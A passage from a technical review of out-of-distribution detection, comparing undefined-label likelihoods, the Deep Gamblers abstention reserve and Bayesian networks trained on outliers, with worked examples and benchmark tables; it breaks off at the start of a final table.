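and for large S the Sth root of A approaches $p_{\max}$. The order can still change when several classes are close to the top. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another has 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24. The second has the higher maximum, yet ten annotators are more likely to agree on the first, because they can do so in two ways. Both images are more than 99.8% undefined, however, so the change of order has little practical effect. If $p_{\max}$ is 0.7, the other classes together add at most 0.000006 to A, compared with 0.028 from the top class.

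The decision to reject still depends on a confidence threshold, but the values of S and c determine it, so the user no longer picks it directly. With two classes, S = 10 and c = 0, "undefined" is the most probable of the three labels whenever the larger class probability is below about 93.3%, because 0.933 to the tenth power is about one half. With c = −2, the threshold falls to about 80.8%.

The radio's cat probability of 95.3% gives an undefined probability of 38.5%, so its most probable label is still cat. The real cat with logits of 14 and 11 also gets 38.5%, because with a tied logit, unlike a fixed one, the undefined probability does not depend on the overall level of the logits.

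Any large improvement must therefore come from training that changes the class probabilities. Li and colleagues warn that a cat-dog network can confidently mistake an airplane for a cat. If the network assigns "cat" a probability of 99.9%, the annotator formula gives "undefined" a probability of only 1%.

### How outliers move the class probabilities

Aitchison points out that agreement is informative even when nobody reveals the class. An image on which annotators agreed probably lies far from the decision boundary, the border where two classes are equally probable, so training on it pushes the boundary away from that region. An outlier labelled "undefined" has the opposite effect, because the network can raise the likelihood of that label only by making the class probabilities more even there. If the outliers cover a large region, the border between two classes has to widen into a broad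 area of even probabilities.

Wang and Aitchison illustrate this with two moons, a toy dataset of points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Without outliers, the model is uncertain along the border between the crescents but confident in much of the empty space beyond them. When they add training outliers around the crescents, the model becomes uncertain in that space too, while the points on the crescents keep confident labels. The toy problem is easier than CIFAR-10 in one respect, because outliers can surround the crescents from every side, while no collection of photographs surrounds the CIFAR-10 classes so completely.

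The tied logit forces this reshaping. A free undefined logit can rise on an outlier while the K class logits stay unchanged, so a network could assign a photograph of a wolf a 99% probability of being undefined and still give "dog" nearly all of the remaining 1%. Under the annotator model with two classes, S = 10 and c = 0, an undefined probability of 99% means that a single annotator would say "dog" no more than about 63% of the time. The network therefore has to give up most of its evidence that the wolf looks like a dog. This might help detection by forcing the shared features to change, or it might hurt classification of real dogs that look like wolves.

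### CIFAR experiments

For their main experiments, Wang and Aitchison trained a Wide ResNet 40-2, an image network with 40 layers and twice the usual width, and used downsampled ImageNet pictures as training outliers. They ran each method with six random seeds. In one test, the training classes were CIFAR-10's ten types of animals and vehicles, and the unseen outliers were SVHN's images of house numbers. None of the SVHN images belong to a CIFAR-10 class, so the test measures how well each method detects images that should be labelled undefined.

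| Method | Averages over weights | Trains on outliers | Target for outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Yes | No | – | 90.42 |
| Outlier Exposure | No | Yes | Equal class probabilities | 93.33 |
| Wang and Aitchison | Yes | Yes | Undefined label | 97.27 |

The combined method ranks 2.73% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6.67% for Outlier Exposure, which uses a similar supply of outliers.

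For these figures, Wang and Aitchison compared the methods by predictive entropy, the entropy of the class probabilities after averaging over the weights, rather than by the undefined probability. Predictive entropy lets them compare the new model with methods that have no undefined label, but the comparison does not test their claim about a matching objective and criterion, because it does not use the criterion that training optimised.

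With one network and two classes, entropy and the undefined probability rank images identically, so the choice of score would not matter. With ten classes, the rankings can differ. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for two classes and zero for the other eight, and another has 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the rest. The second has the higher entropy (0.72 bits against 0.47) but the lower undefined probability (61% against 65%).

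Averaging over weights can make predictive entropy and the undefined probability differ much more. Take again two weight settings, one that gives a 99% probability that an image shows a cat and another that gives a 99% probability that it shows a dog. The entropy of their averaged prediction is one bit, but each setting gives an undefined probability of only 9.6%, and so does their average. As *Logit Disagreement*, a paper on Bayesian detectors, points out, predictive entropy mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The averaged undefined probability responds mainly to the aleatoric part. An AUROC of 97.27% could therefore be due partly to disagreement between weight settings that the undefined label would miss.

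### Separating the likelihood from the Bayesian averaging

Wang and Aitchison's method differs from the Bayesian network by adding both the outliers and the undefined label, so the gap of 6.85 points reflects both the label and the additional data. The weight of the labelled images does not confound the comparison, because it is the same in both methods. The Bayesian network ran at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each label's probability to the tenth power, as S = 10 does.

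Outlier Exposure is the fairer comparison in terms of data, but it trains a single network. The remaining gap of 3.94 points could come from the annotator likelihood, averaging over weights, or the combination of the two. Averaging can improve detection by itself, since different weight settings often make different mistakes on unfamiliar images. Isolating the effect of the likelihood would require either training one network with the undefined label and comparing it with Outlier Exposure, or giving a Bayesian network equal-probability targets and comparing it with the full method.

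The first version of the paper, from February 2021, comes closer to the first of these tests. In that version, Wang and Aitchison trained by maximum likelihood, without averaging over weights, and learned S instead of fixing it. They reported better detection than earlier methods that give outliers no probability, which is evidence that the likelihood can help without Bayesian inference. This doesn't establish how much of the later 3.94 points comes from the likelihood, because the later version also fixed S, so the difference between the two versions' results would reflect both that change and the effect of averaging.

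Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, also object that the undefined class has no weights of its own and that Wang and Aitchison validated it with only one kind of Bayesian network. Kristiadi et al. prefer a free extra logit. The first objection is reasonable if the aim is flexibility, because a free logit can use any feature that marks an outlier, including one that doesn't affect which training class is more probable. In the annotator model, such a feature can affect the undefined probability only through the class probabilities. This restriction also has an advantage, because the undefined probability keeps a definite meaning even when no outliers are available.

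### Independent and identical annotators

The formula gives the probability that annotators disagree if they choose independently, but real annotators may share habits. Suppose ten annotators must label a radio as a cat or a dog. In each session they all see the same misleading hint, which makes each of them 90% likely to choose the answer it favours, and they otherwise choose independently. If the hint favours each answer equally often, each annotator's probabilities across all sessions are even, so the formula gives 99.8% undefined. Within a session, however, all ten agree 34.9% of the time, so the true probability of disagreement is 65.1%. Shared influences of this kind make unanimity more common than the formula predicts.

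Differences between annotators have the opposite effect, though usually a smaller one. If five annotators each have a 99% chance of calling an image a cat and five have an 81% chance, the average is 90%, and all ten say "cat" 33.2% of the time. For ten identical annotators, the formula gives 34.9%.

Strict unanimity is an idealisation. Noci and colleagues note that curators often tolerate some disagreement, and that the papers introducing CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not record how many people labelled each image or how many had to agree. If nine matching votes out of ten were enough, an image with a 90% cat probability would be undefined 26.4% of the time, compared with 65.1% under unanimity. With two classes, this change would not affect how images rank by undefined probability, but it could affect decisions based on a threshold. A hospital that sends a scan to a specialist whenever the undefined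 probability passes 50% would refer a scan with these probabilities only under the unanimity rule.

Many datasets are labelled without a consensus step. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 OOD detectors on classifiers trained with unreliable labels, such as those from crowdsourcing or web scraping, and found that the detectors were poor at separating misclassified in-distribution images from outliers. The annotator likelihood is especially sensitive to false labels because it assumes that S people confirmed each one. If a scraped photograph of a dog has the label "cat" and the network correctly gives cat a probability of 1%, the loss is 46 with S = 10 and c = 0, compared with 4.6 for ordinary cross-entropy. A smaller S would be more suitable for such data.

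Disagreement is also an imperfect sign that no label applies. If only one radiologist in ten recognises a faint tumour, the model labels the scan undefined, although the scan has a correct label. Conversely, if annotators had to label a wolf either "cat" or "dog", nearly all of them would choose "dog", and the annotator model would predict a well-defined label for an animal that belongs to neither class.

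Outliers used in training can override that prediction, because the experimenter labels each one "undefined" without asking annotators. If the outliers include wolves, training lowers the network's dog probability for them until annotator disagreement looks likely. The network may then reject wolves correctly, but its class probabilities no longer describe how a person forced to choose a class would answer.

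## An abstention output trained without outliers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, trained a network with an extra softmax output for abstaining, using only labelled images of the K training classes and no outliers. They designed it for selective classification, in which a system answers the inputs it is likely to get right and leaves the rest to someone else, such as a human expert. The last layer is the same as in a network with a free extra logit, so any difference in what the output means must come from the loss and the training data.

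### Bets and a reserve

Each image is treated as a horse race with K horses. A gambler starts with a stake of 1, bets a share $p_k$ on each class k and holds back a reserve r. The softmax supplies all K + 1 shares, so they add up to one. A bet on the correct label y pays o times its size, bets on other labels pay nothing, and the reserve comes back unchanged. The gambler ends with $o\,p_y+r$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that return:

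$$L(x,y)=-\log\big(o\,p_y(x)+r(x)\big),\qquad r(x)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)=1$$

The logarithm suits a gambler who carries all their money from one race to the next, because the returns multiply and their logarithms add. With o = 1 and no reserve, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

The experimenter chooses o, and only values between 1 and K are useful. If o is below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the gambler should reserve everything. If o is above K, the gambler should reserve nothing, because spreading that money evenly over all the classes guarantees a profit.

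Suppose there are two classes, o is 1.5, and a photograph has a probability q, above one half, of being labelled "cat". Betting on both animals is wasteful, since equal bets of 0.1 on each return 0.15 in total, while the same 0.2 in reserve returns 0.2. The gambler should therefore bet some amount b on cat and reserve the rest. The return is $1+0.5b$ if the label is cat and $1-b$ if it is dog, so the expected log return is

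$$q\log(1+0.5b)+(1-q)\log(1-b)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $b=3q-2$ and $r=3(1-q)$. If q is 0.9, the best bet is 0.7 and the reserve is 0.3. If q is 0.7, the bet falls to 0.1 and the reserve rises to 0.9. When q is two thirds or less, the gambler should not bet.

### Why the reserve is not an undefined label

No training image in *Deep Gamblers* carries the extra label. With ordinary cross-entropy over K + 1 labels, every image would have lowered the extra logit, and the output would have shrunk towards zero. The gambling loss prevents this by rewarding probability placed on the extra output, whichever class is correct.

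That payment means the loss no longer measures the probability of an observed label. For the photograph with a bet of 0.7, the return is 1.35 if the label is cat, so the loss is −0.30. The negative logarithm of a label's probability cannot fall below zero. Dividing the return by o removes the negative values and changes the loss only by a constant, but the resulting scores for the K labels add up to

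$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(p_k+\frac{r}{o}\Big)=1+r\Big(\frac{K}{o}-1\Big)$$

This comes to 1.1 for a reserve of 0.3 and 1.3 for a reserve of 0.9. The scores form a probability distribution for every reserve only when o equals K. The loss is then a likelihood over only the K ordinary labels, for a labeller who picks uniformly at random with probability r. At that payoff, the data do not determine the reserve. For example, with two classes, o = 2 and q = 0.9, bets of 0.9 and 0.1 with no reserve score the same as a single bet of 0.8 with a reserve of 0.2.

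### What the reserve measures

With two classes, the optimal reserve depends only on q. It ranks images in the same order as thresholding the maximum softmax probability of an ideal classifier, except that all images with q below two thirds get the same reserve. If a network gave the radio a 95.3% probability of being labelled "cat", the optimal reserve would be only 14%, the same as for a real cat with that probability.

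With more classes, the reserve can even be low for an ambiguous image. With ten classes and o = 2.2, the payoff used for the best CIFAR-10 network in *Deep Gamblers*, the best reserve is zero for an image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, because betting half the stake on each returns 1.1 times the total stake either way. If the image instead has a 50% chance of being a cat and the other nine classes share the rest equally, the best reserve is about 92%. The maximum class probability is 50% for both images, so a user who wants an expert to settle close calls between cats and dogs would do better with that probability than with the best reserve.

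Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the best reserve can be calculated from the class probabilities without any training, but argue that the loss is valuable because of the features the network learns. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a two-dimensional plot showed clearer gaps between classes in the new network's features than in an ordinary network's. They also used the new network's maximum softmax probability, instead of its reserve, to choose which digits to reject, and the two methods picked almost the same images. This supports their view that the benefit came from the features, and gives little reason to think the reserve carried extra information.

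The training loss does not determine the reserve for an image unlike the training data. The reserve has its own weights, so it could rise on a picture of a radio, but it could also fall without changing the loss.

### Always abstaining

The loss can also lead a network to reserve everything if it does not learn to recognise objects quickly enough early in training. A training step raises the reserve's logit when the gambler ends with less than the initial stake and lowers it when the gambler makes a profit. Suppose an untrained CIFAR-10 network gives each of its 11 outputs the same share and o is 2.2. The gambler then ends with 0.29 of the stake, so every image raises the reserve's logit. Each image also raises the logit of its correct class but lowers those of the other nine, and averaged over ten equally common classes, every class logit falls slightly. Once the network reserves everything,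 its loss is zero and its bets are so small that further training barely changes them.

This probably explains what happened on CIFAR-10, where networks trained with o below 6.3 learned only to abstain. The fix was to train with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 passes through the data and then switch. SVHN needed 50 such passes when o was below 6.0, and a dataset of cats and dogs needed 50 at every value of o.

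### Errors on the training classes

To reject images, the user still picks a cutoff on the reserve, using validation images to reach the desired coverage (the share of images the system answers). One trained network can be used at any coverage. The table gives the percentage of answered images that were misclassified. The figures for the maximum softmax probability come from an earlier paper with the same experimental setup.

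| Coverage | CIFAR-10, maximum softmax | CIFAR-10, reserve | SVHN, maximum softmax | SVHN, reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.12 | 3.21 | 3.24 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.19 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

On CIFAR-10, part of the gain comes from a more accurate network, since the error is lower even when the system answers everything. The SVHN comparison is cleaner because the two networks have almost the same error at full coverage. On that dataset, the reserve cut the error at 90% coverage by about a seventh. The advantage disappeared at low coverage. At 70% coverage on CIFAR-10, the error was 0.42% with the maximum softmax probability and 0.43% with the reserve, while SelectiveNet, which trains a separate network for each coverage, reached 0.32%.

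Every image in these tests belongs to a training class, so the results concern misclassified images rather than OOD inputs. *Deep Gamblers* includes one small test with unfamiliar data. The training set was two overlapping clouds of points on a plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the test set added a third cloud at (5, −5). Rejecting points by entropy removed the third cloud only after most of the other points, whereas rejecting by the reserve removed it about as readily as points on the border between the classes.

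The position of the third cloud makes this test easier than it looks. The ideal border between the two classes is the line $x_1+x_2=0$, which passes through (5, −5), so the two classes are ideally equally probable there. A cloud at (5, 5) would be just as far from the origin, but there the ideal odds for the first class would be $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million to one. A network that extended its border correctly would assign almost all the probability to that class. The test therefore shows that the reserve can extend ambiguity beyond the training data, which is useful, but it doesn't test for the confident mistakes that make OOD detection difficult.

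### The November 2025 comparison

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports a much broader test. It compares 22 confidence scores, including the reserve for networks trained with the gambling loss. The relevant experiments used 280 VGG-13 image networks, each trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100's 20 coarse classes or TinyImageNet. Besides the gambling loss, the paper tests two other training methods that produce a learned confidence score. ConfidNet trains an added network to predict the probability that a finished classifier gives to the correct label. DeVries and Taylor's method gives the network part of the answer during training in exchange for a penalty.

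The OOD datasets fell into near, mid and far groups according to their distance from the training data in the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. For CIFAR-10, the near group was CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the mid group included house numbers, and the far group was textures and scenes. The main measure, AUGRC, averages the risk of accepting a failure over all cutoffs. The evaluation compared OOD images only with correctly classified images from the training classes, so flagging ordinary mistakes did not improve a score's result. Statistical tests on the rankings then identified a leading group of scores that were too close to separate.

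| Task | Scores that recurred in the leading group on VGG-13 |
|---|---|
| Finding misclassified images of training classes | Maximum softmax probability, a generalised entropy, learned confidence |
| Near OOD | Energy score, largest logit, sometimes a nearest-neighbour score |
| Mid OOD | Energy score, angle to the class weights, distance to the class borders |
| Far OOD | Angle to the class weights, distance to the class borders, the nearest-neighbour score |

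The broad pattern was the same for all three training methods. Learned confidence scores were competitive at finding mistakes but were not among the scores that repeatedly ranked best on OOD images, as one would expect if the reserve mainly reflects ambiguity among known classes. With the gambling loss, two scores based on the network's internal features also joined the leading group on far OOD data. One was Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's features with the class averages. The other was the size of the part of those features that lies outside the main directions of the training data. A user of a *Deep Gamblers* network would usually detect OOD images better with one of the top-ranked scores than with the network's reserve. However, the rankings compare scores on the same network, so they do not show whether the gambling loss makes a network better or worse at OOD detection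 than ordinary training does.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier selected the payoff o separately for each score, using validation images of the training classes. On CIFAR-100's 20 coarse classes, the reserve worked best with o = 3, but the energy score, the largest logit and the maximum softmax probability all worked best with o = 20. When o equals the number of classes, the loss becomes an ordinary likelihood and does not reward a reserve. Networks with o = 2.2 abstained too often. In these networks, the ratio of within-class to between-class feature spread reached 1.46, compared with at most 0.3 in any others.

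The results for the gambling loss also depended unusually heavily on the choice of measure. When AUROC and FPR95 replaced AUGRC, the old and new groups of leading scores shared on average only 14% to 26% of their combined members, depending on the distance of the OOD data. For the other two training methods, the overlap was 60% to 73%. It is therefore safer to conclude that the reserve is generally weak on OOD data than to rely on the exact order of the scores that beat it.

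### Deferring and refusing

The reserve is suited to deferring on an input whose correct class is on the list, like the hard scan in Wang and Aitchison's distinction, but not to refusing an input that has no correct class there, like the radio.

Deferring to an expert makes sense when the expert's time costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose a hospital's network chooses between two diagnoses, and a specialist's reading costs a fifth as much as a misdiagnosis. If the specialist is always right, the hospital should refer every scan with more than a 20% chance of error. Under the ideal two-class gambler with o = 1.5, that corresponds to a reserve above 0.6. This decision depends on ambiguity among the known classes, which the hospital can estimate from labelled scans.

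A phone app whose users may photograph anything should refuse to classify photos that fit none of its labels. To do this, it must estimate the probability that none of the labels applies. Labelled photos of cats and dogs contain no information about how often users will photograph radios or what those photos will look like, so the estimate needs either outlier training data or an assumption about outliers.

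When a patient has a new disease, the network should reject every diagnosis on its list, and the hospital should still send the scan to a specialist. The hospital should ask the specialist what the disease is, without limiting the answer to the listed diseases.

A single abstention score is not enough to route these cases correctly. A scan that is equally likely to show either of two diseases and a scan of the wrong body part might both get a reserve of 0.9, although the first needs a specialist and the second must be retaken. The annotator model can also confuse them, because it treats ambiguity as a sign that the label is undefined. A free undefined logit trained on suitable outliers can separate them. It could give the ambiguous scan 49% for each disease and 2% for "undefined", and the scan of the wrong body part 95% for "undefined". The hospital could then use the undefined probability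 to decide whether to refuse, and the relative probabilities of the remaining classes to decide whether to defer.

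## Outliers as data in a Bayesian neural network

A classifier with a free undefined logit learns to recognise outliers only if its training data include some, and researchers had rarely used outliers to train Bayesian neural networks. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig suspected that this was why these networks detected outliers less well than networks trained with Outlier Exposure. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, they compared four ways of including outliers in Bayesian inference. An undefined class with a free logit generally gave the best results.

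### From a prior to an averaged prediction

Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the network's weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network averages over many. Multiplying the prior for each setting θ, $p(\theta)$, by the likelihood of the observed labels gives the posterior, which describes how plausible the setting is after seeing the data, up to a constant:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)$$

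To classify a new input x, the network averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta$$

Suppose there are only two settings, A and B, and the prior makes them equally plausible. The training data consist of one photograph labelled "cat". A gave that label a probability of 90%, and B gave it 30%. A is now three times as plausible as B, so its posterior probability is 75%. If A gives a new photograph an 80% chance of showing a cat and B gives it 20%, the averaged prediction is 65%.

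A real network has far too many weights for an exact calculation of the posterior. The Laplace approximation trains a network in the usual way and then fits a bell-shaped distribution around the resulting weights. Variational Bayes searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. A deep ensemble, which can also be regarded as a rough Bayesian method, trains several networks from different starting points and averages their predictions.

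Many researchers have expected the parameter settings that remain plausible after training to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still recommends model uncertainty as the first choice for OOD detection.

Benchmark results in *probly* (2026) give this some support. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network when trained on ImageNet classes. Evidential networks, which are meant to express the same uncertainty with one network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities, were among the worst methods.

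Even exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that data from a small region can leave a simple model with only one plausible function, which removes epistemic uncertainty everywhere, as in Li and colleagues' objection. They also studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible in regression. With some activation functions, uncertainty rose away from the training data, but with the common ReLU function it did not track the data well. A prior that improves predictions can also make detection worse. When they used a prior that correctly assumed the data followed a repeating pattern, the model's test error halved, but it stayed confident far outside the training range.

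### Why a penalty does not fit and a label does

Outlier Exposure adds a term to the training objective that rewards even class probabilities on outliers:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)+\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}})$$

Adding the extra term works well for finding one good setting of the weights. But a posterior is built only from a prior and a likelihood, so the term must belong to one of them. Kristiadi and colleagues reject putting it in the prior because the prior would then depend on data, which is controversial. Variational Bayes could also no longer easily compute how far its approximation is from the prior.

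The term belongs to the likelihood only if its exponential is the probability of some observation. An arbitrary penalty doesn't correspond to any observation, so nothing determines how strong it should be. If the penalties for A and B differ by 2, the term changes the odds between them by a factor of about 7. Doubling the term's weight raises that factor to about 55. In ordinary training, the weight is a practical choice, but here it would also determine how certain the posterior is.

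A radio labelled "undefined" avoids this problem. If A gives that label a probability of 90% and B gives it 10%, the radio multiplies the odds of A over B by nine, as a labelled cat with the same probabilities would. If the odds were equal beforehand, the averaged probability that a second, similar radio is undefined rises from 50% to 82%. The experimenter still decides how many outliers to include, but each one counts as a single observation.

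### Four likelihoods for outliers

Adding an undefined class requires the fewest changes. Kristiadi and colleagues use a free undefined logit, as in Zhang and LeCun's dustbin method, and keep the ordinary softmax likelihood for the whole dataset. The only new assumption is that "undefined" is the correct label for the outliers. They call this option the most philosophically clean because it requires fewer heuristics than the others.

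Their "soft labels" option keeps K classes but treats every label as a list of K probabilities. A cat's label puts 100% on cat, while an outlier's label puts $1/K$ on each class. The likelihood of such a list comes from the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities that sum to one. If $p_k$ is the network's softmax probability for class k and $y_k$ is the corresponding entry in the label, then

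$$\log p(y\mid x,\theta)=\log\Gamma(\gamma)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\Gamma(\gamma p_k)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\gamma p_k-1)\log y_k$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The experimenter chooses γ, which controls how closely labels should cluster around the network's prediction. For an outlier, the last sum is the same whatever the network predicts, and the sum of the other terms is largest when the class probabilities are equal. With two classes and γ = 10, an even split makes the outlier's label 70 times as likely as a 90–10 split does. Changing γ changes that ratio, so the method keeps some of the arbitrariness of a penalty. Ordinary labels also cause a numerical problem, because they contain zeros and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Smoothing the labels avoids the zeros, but accuracy was still lower. On CIFAR-100, it was 72.3% with soft labels, compared with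 76.6% for the Laplace approximation without outliers.

To avoid that loss, the "mixed labels" option uses the softmax likelihood for training classes and the Dirichlet likelihood for outliers. This assumes that two processes produced the labels, one that outputs a class and another that outputs a list of probabilities.

The last option turns Outlier Exposure into a likelihood. Each outlier enters the dataset K times, once with every label, so an image of a radio is labelled as a cat in one copy and as a dog in another. The log-likelihood of the copies is $\sum_k\log p_k(x)$, which is K times the usual Outlier Exposure term for that image. Such a set of labels is hard to believe if taken literally. If ten people each picked one of ten labels at random, they would choose every label exactly once in only about 0.04% of cases. Each outlier also counts as 100 observations on CIFAR-100 but only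 ten on CIFAR-10, because the count depends on the number of classes and not on the images.

Shen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Be Bayesian by Attachments to Catch More Uncertainty*, object that giving outliers made-up labels leads to a questionable posterior because those labels differ so much from the true ones. Their example is a network trained on handwritten digits that receives a printed digit and a picture of an animal. Both are out of distribution, but the network may classify the printed digit correctly. An "undefined" label avoids the problem for the animal, which has no correct digit label, but it would be false for the printed digit.

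Their alternative protects the main network by training it only on ordinary data. Small Bayesian modules attached to it learn to add more random variation on outliers. On MNIST, with house numbers as test outliers, the full method had an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 97.0% without the separate modules. Its Bayesian justification is weaker than that of an undefined class, because its likelihood divides the probability of the ordinary labels by a power of the probability of the outlier labels. That ratio can exceed one, so it cannot be the probability of a set of class labels.

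### Detection on images

Kristiadi and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, as training outliers, with equal numbers of ordinary images and outliers in each training step. The test outliers for CIFAR-10 were house numbers, classrooms, CIFAR-100 images, pictures of clothing and two kinds of artificial noise. The table gives the average FPR95 (lower is better). Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

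| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 69.4 | 52.4 | 81.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 16.2 | 22.8 | 54.0 |
| Laplace, no outliers | 68.7 | 53.6 | 81.3 |
| Laplace, undefined class | 8.3 | 20.1 | 47.4 |
| Laplace, soft labels | 4.1 | 38.5 | 60.9 |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 14.3 | 21.8 | 52.5 |
| Laplace, Outlier Exposure likelihood | 17.0 | 23.3 | 53.9 |
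| Deep ensemble, no outliers | 61.4 | 32.3 | 73.3 |
| Deep ensemble, undefined class | – | 17.0 | 44.4 |

The undefined class also helped two more elaborate Bayesian methods. One, which samples weights with a guided random walk, improved from 60.3 to 25.0 on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.2%.

The average improvement varied widely between test sets. When the Laplace network was trained on CIFAR-10, nearly half of its improvement came from uniform random noise, on which its FPR95 fell from 92.8 to zero. On CIFAR-100 images, the outliers most similar to the training data, it fell only from 61.4 to 59.6, and Outlier Exposure did slightly better at 57.8. The undefined class had a better average than Outlier Exposure because of its results on images of classrooms and clothing. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100, most of its lead came from one test set of smooth artificial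 noise.

The 2.7-point lead on CIFAR-10 could also be due to chance. The figures are averages over five rounds of prediction, not five separately trained networks, so they do not show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The improvement over Laplace without outliers is much too large and consistent across datasets for such variation to explain it.

### Noise as training outliers, and text

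Outlier photographs are easy to obtain for a photograph classifier, but other applications may have no similar collection of outliers. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with smooth noise, made by scrambling the pixels of training images, blurring the result and changing its contrast. On CIFAR-10, the undefined class with Laplace had an FPR95 of 26.4, against 31.0 for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than Outlier Exposure, at 64.5 against 60.1, and the Outlier Exposure likelihood with Laplace did best, at 56.4.

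These averages are too favourable. They match the detailed results only if smooth noise, the kind of outlier used in training, is counted as a test set with no errors. Without it, the undefined class averages about 80.6 on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.8 for Laplace without outliers. Training on noise therefore taught the CIFAR-100 network to recognise that noise but barely helped it with other outliers. On CIFAR-10, it helped with house numbers, for which FPR95 fell from 35.5 to 6.6, but much less with classrooms or clothing.

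The text experiments used film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and TREC questions sorted by type. The undefined class reduced FPR95 from 100.0 to zero on the reviews and from 96.4 to zero on the questions. Outlier Exposure also reached zero on both, so the test was too easy to show a difference between the two methods.

The undefined class sharply reduced accuracy on the TREC questions, from 75.9% to 43.4%, while Outlier Exposure reached 68.8%. Accuracy on the film reviews did not change. The FPR95 of zero on TREC is therefore weak evidence for the method, since the same network misclassified more than half of the questions it was supposed to classify.

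### Calibration on corrupted images

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Adding the undefined class lowered the Laplace network's ECE on clean images from 7.5 to 6.6 for CIFAR-10 and from 8.3 to 6.1 for CIFAR-100.

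However, the likelihood with the undefined class was less well calibrated than the other three on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images altered by blur, snow and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that corruption makes an image look more like an outlier, so the undefined class takes probability away from the correct label.

Suppose a network without an undefined class gives blurred cats an 80% cat probability and a 20% dog probability. If it labels 80% of a larger mix of such images correctly, it is perfectly calibrated. Adding an undefined class that takes 40% of the probability leaves 48% for cat and 12% for dog. The most probable label is still "cat" and the accuracy is still 80%, but the confidence falls to 48%, so the calibration gap is 32 points. The undefined label is wrong for the blurred cats because they are still cats.

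Kristiadi and colleagues propose to measure calibration only on images with a low undefined probability. This makes sense if the system rejects all the other images, since users then never see their confidence figures. But it is a flawed way to compare networks, because a network could improve its score by assigning a high undefined probability to more of the difficult images. In the example, a cutoff of 10% would remove every blurred image. Comparisons would therefore also need to report the share of images left out.

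Another solution is to measure the undefined probability separately from the choice between the training classes. Dividing 48% by the 60% that remains for the training classes gives 80%, which matches the accuracy, so the network's choice between cat and dog is well calibrated. The whole error lies in the undefined probability, which should have been close to zero. Excluding the blurred images would hide that error, which matters if the system must keep working when a camera is out of focus.

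### Outliers or Bayesian inference

Most of the improvement in detection comes from training on outliers. On CIFAR-10, the Laplace approximation did not improve FPR95, which went from 52.4 to 53.6 for an ordinary network and from 22.8 to 23.3 for one trained with Outlier Exposure. Laplace did improve calibration, lowering the ECE of the Outlier Exposure network from 13.2 to 8.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 15.0 to 4.4 on CIFAR-100. Ensembles helped detection more than Laplace did, but replacing Laplace with an ensemble lowered FPR95 by only 3.1 points when both had the undefined class, whereas adding that class to an ensemble lowered it by 15.3.

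Kristiadi and colleagues did not test an undefined class in an ordinary network, and Wang and Aitchison's main results also lack this comparison. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*. They trained ordinary networks with a free undefined logit, using 100,000 unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images as outliers, and rejected inputs whose undefined probability exceeded a threshold. With CIFAR-10 as the training classes, FPR95 was 2.0% on house numbers and 0.2% on photographs of places, against published figures of 4.8% and 17.3% for Outlier Exposure. With CIFAR-100, the undefined class did much better than Outlier Exposure on photographs of places but had a lower AUROC on house numbers (85.4% against 86.9%) and on random noise.

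The undefined class can therefore work very well without Bayesian inference. The size of its advantage over Outlier Exposure is less certain, because Thulasidasan and colleagues took the Outlier Exposure figures from an earlier paper instead of training both methods on the same outliers.

Bayesian averaging may matter more when training data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) compared Bayesian and ordinary networks trained on at most 5,000 images and no outliers. The table gives the AUROC for detecting outliers by the entropy of each network's predictions, averaged over four sets of outliers. The CIFAR-10 networks started from weights trained on ImageNet.

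| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Bayesian | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Bayesian |
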